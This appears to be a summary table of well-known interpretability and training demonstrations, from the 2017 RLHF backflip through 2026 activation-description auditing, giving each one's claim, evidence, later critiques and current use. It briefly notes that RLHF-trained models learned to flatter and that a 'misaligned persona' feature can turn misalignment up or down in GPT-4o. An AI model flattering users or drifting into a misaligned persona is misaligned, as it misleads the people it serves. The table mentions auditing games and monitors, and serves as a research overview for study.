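| Simulated backflip (2017) | People can teach a behaviour by comparing clips | Eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with mixed results on the games | InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3; models learned to flatter | The technique itself, in training assistants, alongside relatives |
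| Eiffel Tower in Rome (2022) | A small edit to the weights can change a fact | Near-perfect scores on thousands of edits | Weaker under realistic tests; about 10% average success across methods after 1,000 edits | Research; relatives of the tracing experiment are common |
| Forgetting Harry Potter (2023) | Brief fine-tuning stops a model from bringing up the books | Familiarity score down from 0.29 to 0.007 | Question-and-answer tests found the knowledge still there | Research; some developers filter training data instead |
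| Golden Gate Claude (2024) | Clamping one feature can take over a chatbot's topic | Ratings of random features, but no success rate for steering | SAE steering lost to prompting on AxBench | SAE features in safety investigations; steering in safety tests |
| Conscious Llama (2024) | Steering several features can change a model's character | A chart of answer length for a different feature | Goodfire retired the demo and API in 2026 | The company's newer monitors use probes |
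| Planning "rabbit" (2025) | A model chose a rhyme before writing the line | Interventions on 25 poems; insight on about a quarter of prompts | Mixed results in smaller models | Attribution graphs in some investigations |
| Misaligned persona feature (2025) | One feature can turn misalignment up or down | Steering in both directions on GPT-4o | A simpler method found a similar direction in an open model | Research on how misalignment arises |
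| Activations as text (2026) | A model can describe another copy's activations | 12–15% success in an auditing game, against less than 3% | Too recent for much outside testing | Audits before release; related tools in production monitors |
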